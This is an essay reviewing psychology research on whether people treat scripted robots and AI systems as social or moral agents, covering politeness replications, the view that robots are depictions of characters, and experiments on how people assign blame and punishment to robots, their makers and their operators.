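*How People Anthropomorphize Robots* (Fussell, Kiesler and colleagues, 2008) compared people's reactions to a particular robot with their opinions about robots in general. Participants saw a photograph of an interviewer, either a robot or a human, and read transcripts of a health interview in which it was polite or impolite. They summarised the interview in their own words and said whether various adjectives described the interviewer. Later they answered a survey about whether a robot interviewer would have moods, attitudes and feelings. They described the particular robot in strongly human terms, but in the survey they attributed few human traits to robots.

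The finding helps to explain how someone could call Robovie a liar and also say that robots cannot lie. Neither a survey about robots in general nor a recording of the argument would capture both attitudes. But the participants only read transcripts. If that is enough to produce the gap, then the gap does not depend on eye contact or quick replies, and it may come less from interaction than from thinking about one character in one situation. People also describe characters in novels in human terms while knowing that they are invented.

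Meeting a particular robot does not always make people judge it more as they would judge a person. Vazquez, May and colleagues (2011) found in *A Deceptive Robot Referee in a Multiplayer Gaming Environment* that players were more accepting of lying by the robot they had met than of lying by robots in general. Perhaps they had grown fond of it, or a referee's lie in a game seemed harmless. People who reject lying in principle often excuse a particular lie told by a friend, and we would not normally say that only one of these attitudes is sincere. Likewise, there seems to be no good reason to treat only the reaction in the moment, or only the considered answer, as what people really think about a robot.

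### Attempts to repeat the computer experiments

The evidence from desktop computers has become much weaker. Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment at Radboud University in the Netherlands with 132 participants, using the original scripts, and found no difference at all:

| Experiment | Participants in the comparison | Rated on the same computer | Rated on a different computer |
|---|---|---|---|
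| Original (1994) | 20 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Replication (2022) | 132 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

The original difference was roughly one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind. The replication was large enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect a third that size. Heyselaar's explanation is that people respond socially only to technology that is still new to them. In the early 1990s, few people had met a computer that taught them anything or commented on its own performance.

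Heyselaar also mentions that the effect could have been present but hidden. People now tend to assume that computers share data over the internet, so participants may have been polite on both machines in case the first one "found out". This is possible, but it would require people to be equally polite to a computer in the next room.

Novelty may not be the whole explanation. Web surveys were still fairly new when Tourangeau (2001) reported an experiment that varied features such as how much personal feedback a survey gave. The experiment found little support for the idea that people respond socially to such interfaces. The original effect may therefore have been smaller than it first appeared, which would not be surprising in a study with ten people in each group.

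Age may matter too. According to *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, adults aged 18 to 29 no longer respond to computers as social entities, while older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51, still do. If this holds up, it counts against the evolutionary explanation, since both groups have the same evolved brains. The finding fits better with an explanation based on habit, since people can lose habits, or never form them, if they grow up surrounded by talking devices.

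A desktop computer without a face or voice also gives off very few social cues. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* acknowledges the failed replication but expects the effect to apply to chatbots, because they are newer and give off stronger social cues. The same argument would apply to a humanoid robot that looks at you and knows your name. The argument is reasonable, but it is still a prediction.

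One recent experiment with a physical robot gives this view little support. In *One size fits all?*, Nientimp, Müller and colleagues (2026) sent 32 people home for three days with Cozmo, a small toy-like robot that recognises faces and displays emotions. On the first and last days, participants chose one item from sets such as two blue pens and one black pen, knowing that Cozmo would pick from what remained. Taking a blue pen is considerate because it leaves the partner a choice of colour. After three days, participants saw Cozmo as more human-like, but they were no more considerate towards it.

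To address the objection that a robot has no use for a pen, the researchers ran a second study with items that other participants had judged equally valuable to humans and robots. People were more considerate overall than in earlier studies, but presenting the robot as more human-like still made no difference. So people can see a robot as more like a person without treating it better. The participants in the Cozmo study were also young, with an average age of 21, and older people might have behaved differently.

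### Social habits, moral beliefs and hidden scripts

Even if people do respond to robots out of social habit, most of these habits, such as returning a greeting, have no moral content. Sparing a computer's "feelings" in a questionnaire is slightly closer to moral concern because it looks considerate, but people are also polite to those they despise. Of the studies here, only Kahn's interviews asked people at length whether a robot they had just met was morally accountable. Participants answered a human researcher in an adjacent room, away from the robot, so their answers are better evidence of moral belief than anything they said to Robovie, and are hard to attribute to reflex.

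The interviews cannot show that the belief survives knowledge of the script. Ackerman notes that, as far as the participants knew, they were talking to an autonomous machine. They did not know that Robovie would announce five items however many they found. A participant who believed that Robovie had watched the game and reached its own verdict had some reason to blame it for that verdict. That reason disappears if somebody wrote the verdict in advance, and it then makes more sense to blame the researchers.

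The politeness experiment, which founded this tradition, also concealed its script. The researchers told participants that the computer would choose facts to suit what they already knew, so that they would feel they were interacting with it rather than just reading. In fact, everyone received the same 20 facts, the same 12 questions and the same marks. Participants knew that computers in general are programmed, but they believed this one was responding to them. Only experiments that deliberately disclose the script can show whether people would be as polite to a computer they knew would praise itself whatever they answered.

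## The view that people play along with a character

People who argue with a scripted robot may be playing along with a character, as people do when they chat with a ventriloquist's dummy or an actress dressed as Snow White. The senator who asked Shari Lewis whether she agreed with her puppet may also have known that Lewis was speaking for it. If people are playing along with the robot, they have not forgotten the script or granted the robot any moral standing.

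Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, argue that people treat a social robot as a depiction of a social agent, much as they treat a statue as a depiction of a person. They use this idea to explain why people talk to robots as if to people or pets while knowing that robots are mechanical.

One of their examples is Smooth, a robot that offered water to three Danish adults and then said "Cheers!" in English. One of the three raised her glass and said "Cheers" back, although the robot had no arms and could not drink. She then talked to her companions in Danish, which would have been very impolite in front of a real person. If she had been responding to Smooth only as a social being, it is hard to see why she turned away from it so quickly. Someone chatting with a puppet can just as quickly turn to a friend and remark on the puppeteer's skill.

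### The machine, the depiction and the character

On this account, every depiction has three levels. A viewer could truthfully describe Michelangelo's *David* as marble, as a statue or as David preparing to fight Goliath. Clark and Fischer call these levels the base scene, the depiction proper and the scene depicted. For a robot, the base scene is the physical machine, the depiction proper is the machine's shape, movement and voice understood as a portrayal, and the scene depicted contains the character.

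People talking to a puppet or a robot imagine that a character is in the room with them, whereas a film audience imagines being somewhere else. Both engage with the character while keeping track of how the performance works. For example, people watching *Hamlet* feel horror when Hamlet stabs Polonius, but they don't try to help the actor because they know he is unhurt.

Suppose Bender, a scripted robot, says "You should push him" about the man on the footbridge, and the listener replies that this would be murder. At the level of the machine, a loudspeaker plays a stored sentence while motors turn a plastic head, and the reply doesn't affect the next line. At the level of the depiction, the voice and head movement portray somebody giving advice. At the level of the character, Bender recommends killing a man, and the listener tells Bender that killing him would be wrong.

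The listener can know that the machine is scripted and still object to what Bender says, because the objection is to the character. Bender is a moral agent with a bad opinion about killing only within the pretence, and the listener does not think that the actual loudspeaker has done anything wrong.

An argument with a robot character can still be serious. Clark and Fischer point out that when a robot character kicks a football to someone, the ball and the kick are real. Similarly, that five deaths are worse than one is a reason to push, whether a person or a recording mentions it. Lee's participants could have thought hard about killing while only pretending that Bender cared what they decided.

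The character does not have to resemble a human. Participants who told Bender that robots have no feelings may still have been pretending, and addressing a robot character that has none. This makes the view flexible but harder to test, because both warm and dismissive remarks can count as playing along.

### Who is responsible for what the robot says

Clark and Fischer call the people responsible for a depiction its authorities. For a robot, these are its designers, makers and owners. They compare the robot to an employee acting on someone else's behalf. If a server in a bakery insults a customer, the customer blames the server but holds the bakery legally responsible. Similarly, a student may blame a robot maths tutor for an error but hold the school or the robotics company responsible. Bender's listener could reproach Bender for recommending murder and then complain to the university about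 the experiment.

Carroll identifies a weakness in the comparison in the commentary *When Pinocchio becomes a real boy*. A human employee can step outside the job and act on their own authority, but a social robot never does. The customer can blame the server as well as the bakery because the server could have kept quiet, whereas a scripted robot could not have said anything else. On Clark and Fischer's account, any blame people direct at the robot itself therefore seems to be part of the pretence.

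Franklin, Awad and colleagues, in *Unpredictable robots elicit responsibility attributions*, reply that people do hold robots partly responsible, and that this need not reduce the responsibility they assign to the humans involved. Their main cases are robots that learn and then behave in ways their programmers could not predict. This objection is weaker for a scripted robot, because whoever wrote its line "You should push him" could predict exactly what it would say.

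### People who decline to play

If people are playing along with a character, some of them should refuse to. Fischer found this when people had to guide Aibo, Sony's robot dog, along a route by talking to it. Aibo began by asking how they were. Some answered and asked the same in return, but one paused for two seconds and told it to go straight. In another study, about half of the people who typed messages to a robot receptionist began with a greeting, and they were also more polite later and made more small talk than the others.

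The share of people who return a robot's greeting varies a lot between settings. Clark and Fischer report 97% for children and teenagers meeting Robovie, 78% for visitors to a Danish concert hall and 40% for people in a laboratory with a robotic wheelchair. They take this variation as evidence against Reeves and Nass's claim that people automatically respond socially to machines. But people also ignore greetings from human strangers, especially when they are busy, and Clark and Fischer give no comparable figures for a human greeter.

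Bigman, Surdel and Ferguson, in *Trait attribution explains human–robot interactions*, offer the simpler explanation that people differ in how many human traits they see in outsiders, pets and robots, and that their impressions change during a conversation. This could explain both the refusals and the sudden switches without assuming that people are pretending. But they concede that it does not explain why people sometimes seem to suspend their disbelief knowingly.

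### Objections that people respond to the machine itself

The journal published the article with a set of commentaries, many of them critical. In *People treat social robots as real social agents*, Eng, Yam and Gray compare robots to the actors in a haunted house. Visitors know that the werewolf is an actor, but this matters very little when it chases them down a dark corridor. Eng and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people apologised to and bargained with a robotic cat that pleaded with them not to switch it off.

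This evidence seems weaker than they suggest, because people can feel strong emotion about something they know is fiction. Visitors to a haunted house scream, but they don't call the police, and they may well go again. Clark and Fischer cite a study in which 150 women watched a five-minute clip from the film *Steel Magnolias*, and about a fifth of them cried. We would also expect someone who was playing along to apologize to the cat.

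A better objection comes from *Fictional emotions and emotional reactions to social robots*, where Blatter and Weber-Guskar observe that emotions about fiction usually motivate us only weakly, yet some soldiers have risked their lives to save robots they worked with. Clark and Fischer give a contrary example of a woman who would rush to help an injured man but not a damaged robot, but they invented it. Blatter and Weber-Guskar suggest that people might distinguish the levels in their thinking but not in their feelings. The soldiers' actions are hard for the view to explain, though the soldiers may also have valued the robots as equipment that kept their unit alive.

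Pretence is also normally voluntary, and some reactions to robots don't seem to be. Förster, Broz and Neerincx, in *Taking a strong interactional stance*, describe a man who taught the names of shapes to Deechee, a childlike humanoid. He had switched to one-word speech because he thought it would suit the robot's learning algorithm. When Deechee said "done" at the wrong moment, he burst out, "no! don't say done!" Förster and colleagues argue that the interaction pulled him into treating Deechee as a being with wants or emotions. But the experimenters had told him to talk to Deechee as if it were a two-year-old, so he may have been slipping back into the pretence they had asked for.

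In *Autonomous social robots are real in the mind's eye of many*, Caruana and Cross raise the most important objection for Wizard of Oz experiments. A ventriloquist sits beside the dummy, whereas a robot's operator is out of sight, and many people believe that the robot is acting by itself. People can't play along with a pretence they don't know about, so the view is much more plausible for people who know about the script than for the participants who accused Robovie of cheating.

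Malle and Zhao (2023), in *The now and future of social robots as depictions*, separate the claim that robots are depictions from the claim that people think of them as depictions, which Clark and Fischer conflate. The first can be true without the second, as when a museum visitor mistakes a waxwork guard for a real one and asks it for directions. Only the second claim is about what people attribute to robots. *The second-order problem of other minds* (2023) proposes an alternative to that claim: people may see robots as real social agents, but with more limited capacities and moral rights than humans.

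Two other commentaries question whether depiction is the right concept. According to *Dancing robots* (2023), robots really perform social interactions, as a dancer really dances, rather than depicting them. *Who's there?* argues that all social interaction involves depicting roles, so depiction would not distinguish a robot from a waiter. The two still differ in a morally important way, because a rude customer can hurt the person playing the waiter's role, whereas the robot's role is played by a machine.

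In *On depicting social agents*, Clark and Fischer (2023) responded to the commentaries by discussing how realistic social agents are, how people experience and communicate with robots, and how anthropomorphism and the attribution of traits relate to their proposal. Settling the disagreement about costly behaviour requires evidence, but in *The Dorian Gray Refutation*, Bartneck complains that the theory is too complex and imprecise to test properly.

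### Ironic and sincere attribution

Two people can say the same thing to a robot and believe very different things about it. In *All too human?*, Shevlin distinguishes between ironic and sincere attributions of mental states to artificial companions. An attribution is ironic if the speaker does not mean it literally and would not endorse it on reflection, as when we say that a videogame character wants revenge. It is sincere if the speaker means it literally, as when we say that a dog is frightened of thunder. Shevlin regards these as the ends of a continuum, since users may be only half serious or unsure what they believe.

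Shevlin thinks many users of companion chatbots are closer to being sincere than to playing along. When Replika's maker suspended erotic roleplay in the chatbot in January 2023, one user said "They took away my best friend", and another said that the person they knew was gone. The first user could have been playing along, because people can miss a routine that mattered to them without believing it involved another mind. The second remark sounds more like a belief that something happened to the companion itself.

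In *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), Shevlin cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries. About a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious, though some may have since changed their minds. Another study found that about two-thirds of participants gave ChatGPT a greater than zero probability of having conscious experiences, but this would include anyone who put the chance at 1%. Both results concern chatbots that compose their own replies, and people may be more sceptical about a robot that recites lines.

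Shevlin argues that a merely playful attitude is hard to sustain, because designers build companion chatbots to trigger social reflexes that the user must keep suppressing. Shevlin adds that a stage character's behaviour makes sense because a real actor intends it, and it is unclear who the equivalent of the actor is for a language model. A scripted robot such as Bender does not raise this second problem, because the intentions of the person who wrote its lines explain why the lines make sense.

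Attachment alone is not good evidence that people sincerely attribute moral agency or patiency to a machine. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) describes a survey of 204 people and 30 interviews with heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika. Participants formed deep attachments to the chatbots but denied that the chatbots had "real" human qualities.

### Saying outright that a robot has a mind

Asking people directly is one way to separate the two kinds of attribution. In *It feels, therefore it is*, Koban and Banks (2023) reanalysed six studies in which a total of 967 participants watched or met the same humanoid robot, Ray. Participants rated how far they agreed that Ray had each of 20 mental capacities (mind perception) and answered yes or no to whether it had "a mind" (mind ascription). Someone playing along might rate Ray's capacities highly, as they might rate Hamlet's intelligence,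 but still say that it doesn't have a mind.

About half of the participants said yes. The exact figure is uncertain because the published table gives 70% for the first study, but the regression for that study implies 30%. The table probably swaps the two answers. Correcting this changes the figure across the six studies from 53% to 48%.

The analysis also estimated how each type of capacity was related to saying yes, holding the other two constant:

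| Capacity | Sample item | Range of study averages (1 to 7) | Odds of "yes" for each extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective | "feeling happy" | 2.55 to 3.73 | Multiplied by 1.76 |
| Reality interaction | "moving on their own" | 4.59 to 5.53 | Multiplied by 1.40 |
| Social-moral | "telling right from wrong" | 3.73 to 4.62 | No reliable change |

Among participants who otherwise gave Ray the same ratings, those who rated Ray's feelings three points higher had about five times the odds of saying that Ray had a mind. Ratings of social and moral capacities made no reliable difference. These results fit participants' emphasis on Bender's lack of feelings. The analysis cannot show whether seeing feelings leads people to ascribe a mind or the other way round.

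If everyone were just playing along, far fewer than half of the participants should have said yes. But a hidden operator controlled Ray using preset responses, so many participants may not have known about the script. The same may be true of Robovie's participants.

Clark and Fischer could also reply that the question was ambiguous. They discuss a study in which 90 children and teenagers answered questions about Robovie. Sixty per cent said it had feelings and 89% said a person could sell it, so at least 49% said both. Clark and Fischer argue that "Robovie" can refer to the character, which has feelings, or to the machine, which people can sell. "Ray" could be ambiguous in the same way, especially because the researchers called the robot "she" and asked people to judge by what they had seen and heard.

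This reply is plausible, but if every "yes" can be about the character and every "no" about the machine, no answer could count against the view. Researchers could fix this by also asking whether the machine itself has a mind, apart from any character it portrays.

### What the view predicts

The view makes three predictions, and it differs from its rivals mainly in the combination:

| Situation | People are playing along | People grant real moral standing | People respond out of social habit |
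|---|---|---|---|
| They learn that the robot is scripted | Little changes | They blame it less if they thought it chose its words | Little changes during the conversation |
| Someone asks what they really believe | They readily say that it is only a machine | They stand by their judgement | They deny having treated it socially |
| Treating it well becomes costly | They stop | They accept some cost | They stop once they think about it |

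The first prediction applies only to people who already assumed there was a script. Even for them, disclosure could make arguing with the character less rewarding, if it meant the character could not respond to what they said. So if people talked to the robot less after disclosure, that would not prove they had sincerely believed in it.

The second prediction depends on people knowing that they are pretending. Rueben (2023) argues in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult* that people may be unable to report this accurately. If so, some failures to correct themselves would not count against the view. But if people can't tell that they are pretending, it becomes difficult to distinguish pretence from the unreflective habits that Nass and Moon describe.

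The third prediction seems the most useful, because people have little reason to make a large sacrifice for a character they know is fictional. Small sacrifices are less informative. People pay for theatre tickets, and someone might spend a few minutes comforting a robot because they enjoy the game.

### Young children and lasting distress

The view is less well supported for young children. They use dolls as pretend characters by the age of two, and by three or four they can switch between directing a game and acting in it. But they do not distinguish fictional worlds as adults do until they are at least seven, and Clark and Fischer leave open what children of different ages understand about robots. Koban and Banks mention researchers who doubt that children are pretending when they attribute a mind to a robot. A four-year-old who comforts a robot may be playing or may think that it is sad,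 and could behave the same way in either case.

The view also has trouble explaining adults whose distress persists after they have thought about it. Someone who cries at a film will normally agree afterwards that nobody died. A Replika user who still grieves weeks later might miss the conversations, which really took place, and that grief is consistent with the view. But a user who has reflected calmly and still believes that the company wronged the companion as well as its customers is sincerely attributing moral patiency to the companion, which the view cannot explain.

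## The view that people treat a programmed robot as a tool and hold its makers responsible

People may see a scripted robot as a moral tool, meaning a device used in moral matters whose acts they attribute to the people who made or use it. People who object to what the robot says would then blame whoever wrote its script, if anyone. Similarly, a driver whose satnav directs them into a river may swear at it, but they will complain to the company that made it.

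People can treat a robot as a tool and still care a great deal about what it does, just as we get angry when a car's brakes fail without thinking the brakes have wronged us.

### How people rate current AI systems

In the broadest recent comparison, Ladak and colleagues (2025) asked 975 adults in the United States to each rate 13 entities from a list of 26. The list included 14 AI systems, as well as people, animals, objects, a river and a corporation. Participants saw a picture and a two-sentence description of each entity they rated.

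| Rating (0 to 100) | Lowest object | Lowest AI system | Highest AI system | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 4 (rock) | 22 (Jennie, a robot puppy) | 39 (Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy) | 94 |
| Experience | 4 (plate) | 5 (Roomba) | 17 (Jennie) | 97 |
| Moral agency | 9 (plate) | 23 (Roomba) | 55 (self-driving Tesla) | 94 |
| Moral patiency | 12 (rock) | 18 (Roomba) | 36 (Jennie) | 95 |

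Participants gave every AI system much less moral agency than an adult human or a corporation. The Tesla scored about the same as a chimpanzee, and ChatGPT about the same as a cat. All 14 systems scored below an ant on moral patiency.

Even these ratings may overstate how much people see the machines themselves as moral agents. Participants rated the Tesla's responsibility after reading that Tesla designed it and that it drives with human supervision, so some may have been thinking of the company or the driver. Ladak and colleagues acknowledge that their two questions about moral agency cannot fully separate judgments of an AI system from judgments of its makers and users, although a further analysis suggested this was unlikely to explain their results.

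Cicero's scores also suggest that people based their moral agency ratings on more than how much of a mind they thought a machine had. They rated Cicero highest in agency of all the AI systems, but in moral agency they rated it above only the Roomba and the chess program AlphaZero. The moral agency ratings may partly reflect how much harm a system could do, since a car can kill someone and a board-game program cannot. Across the AI systems, perceived agency and experience together explained only about 11% of the variation in moral agency.

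Participants rated a corporation low in capacity for experience but very high in moral agency, which complicates the idea that people withhold moral agency from robots because robots lack feelings. Perhaps participants were thinking of the corporation's executives, who have feelings. If so, people are used to holding something without feelings responsible as a way of holding the people behind it responsible, and they could treat a robot similarly.

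Adults also seem more sceptical than children. *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* compared judgements of a human boy and a humanoid robot. Children generally attributed moral standing and a mental life to the robot, while adults overwhelmingly denied that it had either.

Participants gave these ratings before AI systems became much more capable, so some may already be out of date, although robots that recite a script have not become more capable.

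### Cause, wrongness, blame and punishment

Suppose a scripted guide robot in a museum directs visitors to the back stairs, where builders have just removed a step, and someone falls. The robot's announcement and the missing step both contributed to the fall, and it was wrong to send visitors that way. But blaming the robot means thinking it deserves criticism for what it did, and most of us would sooner blame the staff who failed to update the script. Punishing the robot would go further, by imposing something unpleasant on it because we think it deserves it. Staff might unplug it after the accident, but only to keep visitors safe.

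Someone who regards the robot as a tool can therefore agree that it caused harm, and even did the wrong thing, while refusing to blame or punish it. Many people do make this distinction. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz asked people to judge a robot or another artificial agent in a moral dilemma and explain their answers. In the first of three experiments, 16.9% of participants rejected artificial agents as targets of wrongness judgements, but 35.5% rejected them as targets of blame. The figures for blame in the other two experiments were 32.5% and 23%, again about twice those for wrongness. Malle and Scheutz attribute the difference to wrongness being more a judgement of an action, and blame a judgement of whoever performed it.

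These participants objected without being asked whether a robot was a suitable target of blame, so others may have had the same doubts and answered the question anyway. But most participants went along with blaming an artificial agent, at least for the purposes of the story.

### Robots and humans in identical dilemmas

In the story, four miners in a coal mine are trapped in a runaway train. A repairman, a repair robot or an AI system can save them by diverting the train onto a side track, where it will kill one miner. Participants read that the agent had diverted the train or had decided not to, and then rated on a slider how much blame the agent deserved. Drawings showed the robot as either mechanical or humanoid, with the same description for both.

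In 2015, Malle and colleagues found that people blamed a human more for sacrificing one miner than for letting four die, but did not do the same for a robot. Two of the three new experiments found a similar pattern for the mechanical robot. In the third experiment, the agent instead saved the four by dropping a cart onto the tracks.

| Experiment | Agent | Average blame for sacrificing one | Average blame for letting four die |
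|---|---|---|---|
| First (neutral wording) | Human | 47.9 | 27.8 |
| First (neutral wording) | Mechanical robot | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Third (with pictures) | Human | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| Third (with pictures) | Mechanical robot | 33.6 | 38.7 |

This is roughly how we would expect people to judge a safety device. People don't think an automatic points system should hesitate to do harm itself, so they may simply want it to minimise deaths. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes more than 80 experiments that led to a similar conclusion: people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by their intentions.

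However, the evidence for this pattern is shaky. The second experiment, the largest with 941 participants, did not reproduce it. In the third, the difference between the human and the pictured mechanical robot had a p-value of .08. The humanoid robot also fits the tool view less well, because participants' blame for it followed the same pattern as their blame for the human. If a drawing of a more human-like body changes how people allocate blame, they are not reasoning only from the fact that the robot is a machine.

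The average blame for a robot can also be misleading, because it combines people who rejected the robot as a target, and often set the slider to zero, with people who accepted it. In the first experiment, participants who saw a single picture gave the mechanical robot less blame than the human (27.8 compared with 38.7), but this difference disappeared when the researchers excluded everyone who had rejected the robot as a target. So a substantial minority refuses to blame the robot at all, and the rest blame it about as much as they would a person.

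The story itself may have discouraged refusals. It says the robot "needs to decide" and then "decides", and it does not mention a program, so participants who accepted its premise were not judging a scripted robot.

### A robot that admits it did wrong

In *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, Lee and colleagues ran two online studies, with 108 American and 106 Dutch participants. Participants watched four short videos in which a Nao robot told a similar mining story as if it were its own experience. The robot asked whether they would flip the switch, then said that it had not done so and that four people had died. For half the participants, it reported this flatly. For the others, it looked down, its eyes glowed blue, and it said that it felt "guilty and ashamed".

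The emotional version worked as intended, in that participants saw more experience in the robot, and also more agency. But the title of the paper is misleading about how much people blamed and punished it. These are the average ratings for the four deaths, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("maximal"):

| Study | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| American, online | 3.13 | 2.64 |
| Dutch, online | 2.59 | 2.18 |

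If anything, people blamed the robot slightly more than they wanted to punish it, but they did little of either. The paper's title is based instead on regression models, which test whether some ratings predict others. In the main analyses, ratings of the robot's mind helped to predict who would punish it but not who would blame it. This finding is about which participants favoured punishment, so it could hold even if hardly any of them did.

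The models also provide little evidence that people punish a robot because it seems unfeeling. In the American study, after controlling for what participants would have done themselves, those who saw more experience in the robot favoured more punishment. In the Dutch study, the relationship between perceived experience and punishment depended on how much agency participants saw in the robot.

In the third study, 106 people met the robot in person in a laboratory in Eindhoven, while hidden experimenters controlled it. Perceived agency and experience no longer predicted blame or punishment. Lee and colleagues' conclusion that people in the laboratory were unwilling to blame or punish the robot does not follow from this. They do not report average blame or punishment for this study, and the models could fail to predict who blamed the robot even if many people did. Participants whose anger or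 disgust increased during the session tended to assign more blame and punishment, so at least some were willing to blame and punish the robot.

If people really are more lenient in person, social norms may be one reason. Lee and colleagues suggest that participants who had met the experimenters might have felt more bound by norms such as not damaging other people's property, which would fit the tool view fairly well. But people might also be reluctant to condemn a robot sitting in front of them, which would suggest that they saw it as more than property.

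It is unclear what participants meant by punishing a robot. Lee and colleagues suggest that punishment might express anger when there is no suitable person to blame, even if the robot cannot suffer. Participants could rate only the robot, so those who thought its designers deserved punishment could not say so.

### Machines that make moral decisions

People's reluctance to let machines decide moral questions in the first place is much clearer than their views on punishment. Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, ran nine studies in 2018. In the first four, participants used a five-point scale to rate how acceptable it was for a human or a machine to make a particular kind of decision:

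| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life and death while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release prisoners on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| A missile strike that kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

These differences are large. In the last two cases, the human and the machine made the same decision with the same result, so participants were not just assuming that a machine would choose badly. The aversion also persisted when the outcome was good.

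Bigman and Gray attribute the aversion partly to mind perception. In the parole study, participants gave a supercomputer called CompNet an average of 2.73 out of 5 for agency but only 1.20 for experience, and both ratings were statistically linked to its lower acceptability. But when the researchers raised a machine's perceived experience in a later study, the aversion did not shrink. This is some evidence against the idea that people would trust a robot with moral decisions if it had feelings. Emphasising a machine's superior expertise reduced the aversion, but only when the advantage was especially obvious.

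People found the machine more acceptable when it was limited to giving advice, as we would expect if they think of it as a moral tool. A judge who consults a risk score is still answerable for the sentence, just as a doctor is answerable for a diagnosis based on a scan.

However, people can refuse to let a machine make a decision and still think it could be blamed if it did. We blame children for some things, even though we do not let them decide whether to operate on their siblings. The aversion also seems more selective than the title of Bigman and Gray's paper suggests. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* points out that people object when a machine decides to medicate a patient by force, but accept a robot nurse disobeying orders that would violate a patient's autonomy. They may object to machines overruling people more than to machines making moral decisions as such.

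### Evidence that people do blame machines

Other studies suggest that people are willing to blame a machine. For example, most of the participants whom Robovie denied a prize held it at least partly accountable. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) asked 513 people about a human, a corporation or a robot that polluted groundwater by using a fertiliser. Participants gave fairly similar ratings of wrongness and blame for all three, although Ladak and colleagues note that the robot received less blame than the other two.

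*Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021) reports a related experiment with 347 people. It tested the idea that people blame an AI system because they think it can have a guilty state of mind, such as knowingly taking a risk. That idea would explain why people blame the robots in these stories, but it gives them less reason to blame a scripted robot, which has not considered any risk.

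People may also hold machines to stricter standards than humans. In *Good Robots, Bad Robots*, Banks (2020) compared reactions to humans and robots that upheld or violated moral norms such as fairness and loyalty, first in an online survey and then in a smaller laboratory study. Banks concluded that machines bear a greater burden to behave morally, however blameworthy they are. Similarly, *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 participants on who should be rescued after an accident. Participants approved more of a robot that saved one innocent victim than of one that saved two people who had caused the accident, so people do not always want a machine to save the most people.

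People can demand more of robots than of humans without seeing robots as moral agents. We demand more of a lift than of a person carrying us upstairs, because we expect the lift's makers to have tested it. Similarly, a rule about whom a rescue robot should save could equally be a rule about what its programmers should tell it to do. Banks's conclusion also separates what people demand of robots from how much they blame them, since a heavy burden to behave well is compatible with little blame for behaving badly.

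*The AI Double Standard* (2024) found that one AI system's bad behaviour affects how people judge other AI systems. This finding also has two plausible readings. People may be generalising about the moral character of AI systems, as prejudiced people do about a group of humans, or about a type of product, as they would if one brand of phone caught fire. The second reading seems more natural for two robots that run the same script, because a bad line in one will also be in the other.

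### How autonomy affects who gets the blame

The experiments most relevant to scripted robots vary how autonomous a machine appears. North Carolina State University's *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?* describes a study in which Furlough, Stokes and Gillan asked 164 people to read about workplace accidents and divide the blame among a human, a robot and the environment. When the robot was autonomous and the human was only monitoring it, participants blamed the robot almost as much as the human. When the human was operating the robot, they blamed the robot almost as little as the environment. Gillan told Inverse that the results were much the same for military, medical, and factory or warehouse settings.

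This is a big effect, and it suggests that people do not blame machines indiscriminately. But participants were dividing blame, so giving more to the robot meant giving less to something else. *Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2023) asked about each party separately. In two of its studies, people read about accidents such as a metal rod piercing a factory worker's shoulder. The stories differed only in whether they called the equipment an "autonomous robot" or a "machine". Participants blamed the robot more than the machine, but only by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale.

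Part of that small difference may reflect judgments about causation rather than blame. One of the three statements in the blame score was that the robot or machine "caused this accident to happen", which someone could also say of a falling branch. The third study avoided this problem by asking only about moral responsibility and blameworthiness. In that study, 282 people read about a military robot that fired its machine gun during a raid and killed a girl. Half of them had read that the robot had sophisticated sensors, planning abilities and little human oversight, and half had read that it was more basic.

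| Average blame (1 to 7) | More basic robot | More sophisticated robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 2.95 | 3.53 |
| Commanding officer | 5.03 | 5.02 |
| Operator | 4.90 | 4.73 |

Participants blamed the sophisticated robot more, but they did not reliably blame either human any less. The humans received far more blame than the robot in both cases. This supports Franklin and colleagues' point that people can blame a robot without blaming the humans involved any less, and it weakens the inference that people who blame a robot do not see it as a tool.

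None of the humans in these studies made the robot, so the best evidence about makers comes from self-driving cars. Dawtry and Callan describe a 2016 study by Li and colleagues in which a car's autonomy mainly increased blame for its manufacturer and the government. Participants also blamed the self-driving car more than an ordinary car, but less than they blamed the ordinary car's driver. Autonomy thus seems to shift much of the blame from the machine's user to those who built or approved it, and a smaller share to the machine itself.

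Komatsu (2016) included designers and owners in a version of the trolley problem. Lee and colleagues report that participants blamed the robot, its designer and its owner when the robot diverted the trolley and killed one person, but blamed the three inconsistently when it did nothing. Perhaps an action is easier to trace to someone's design than a failure to act. According to *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, Komatsu found no difference in how morally wrong people judged the robot's and a human's choices to be. People can therefore apply the same standard to a robot's act as to a human's and still blame the robot's designer and owner.

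Making an AI system seem more like a person appears to shift some blame back to it. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes a study of real cases, such as software that labelled photographs in a racist way. Participants could blame the AI system, its programmer, the company or the government, and they tended to blame the system more if they thought it had a more human-like mind. A scripted robot with a face and a name might therefore attract blame even though it is much less sophisticated than the photo software.

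Kim and Hinds (2006), in *Who Should I Blame?*, studied how a robot's autonomy and transparency affect blame when people and robots work together. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of one result, people blamed one another and not the robot when it explained its mistakes. An explanation may make an error look like the predictable result of an instruction, and so draw attention to whoever gave the instruction. But people are also more forgiving of colleagues who explain themselves, so this result does not show that participants saw the robot as a tool.

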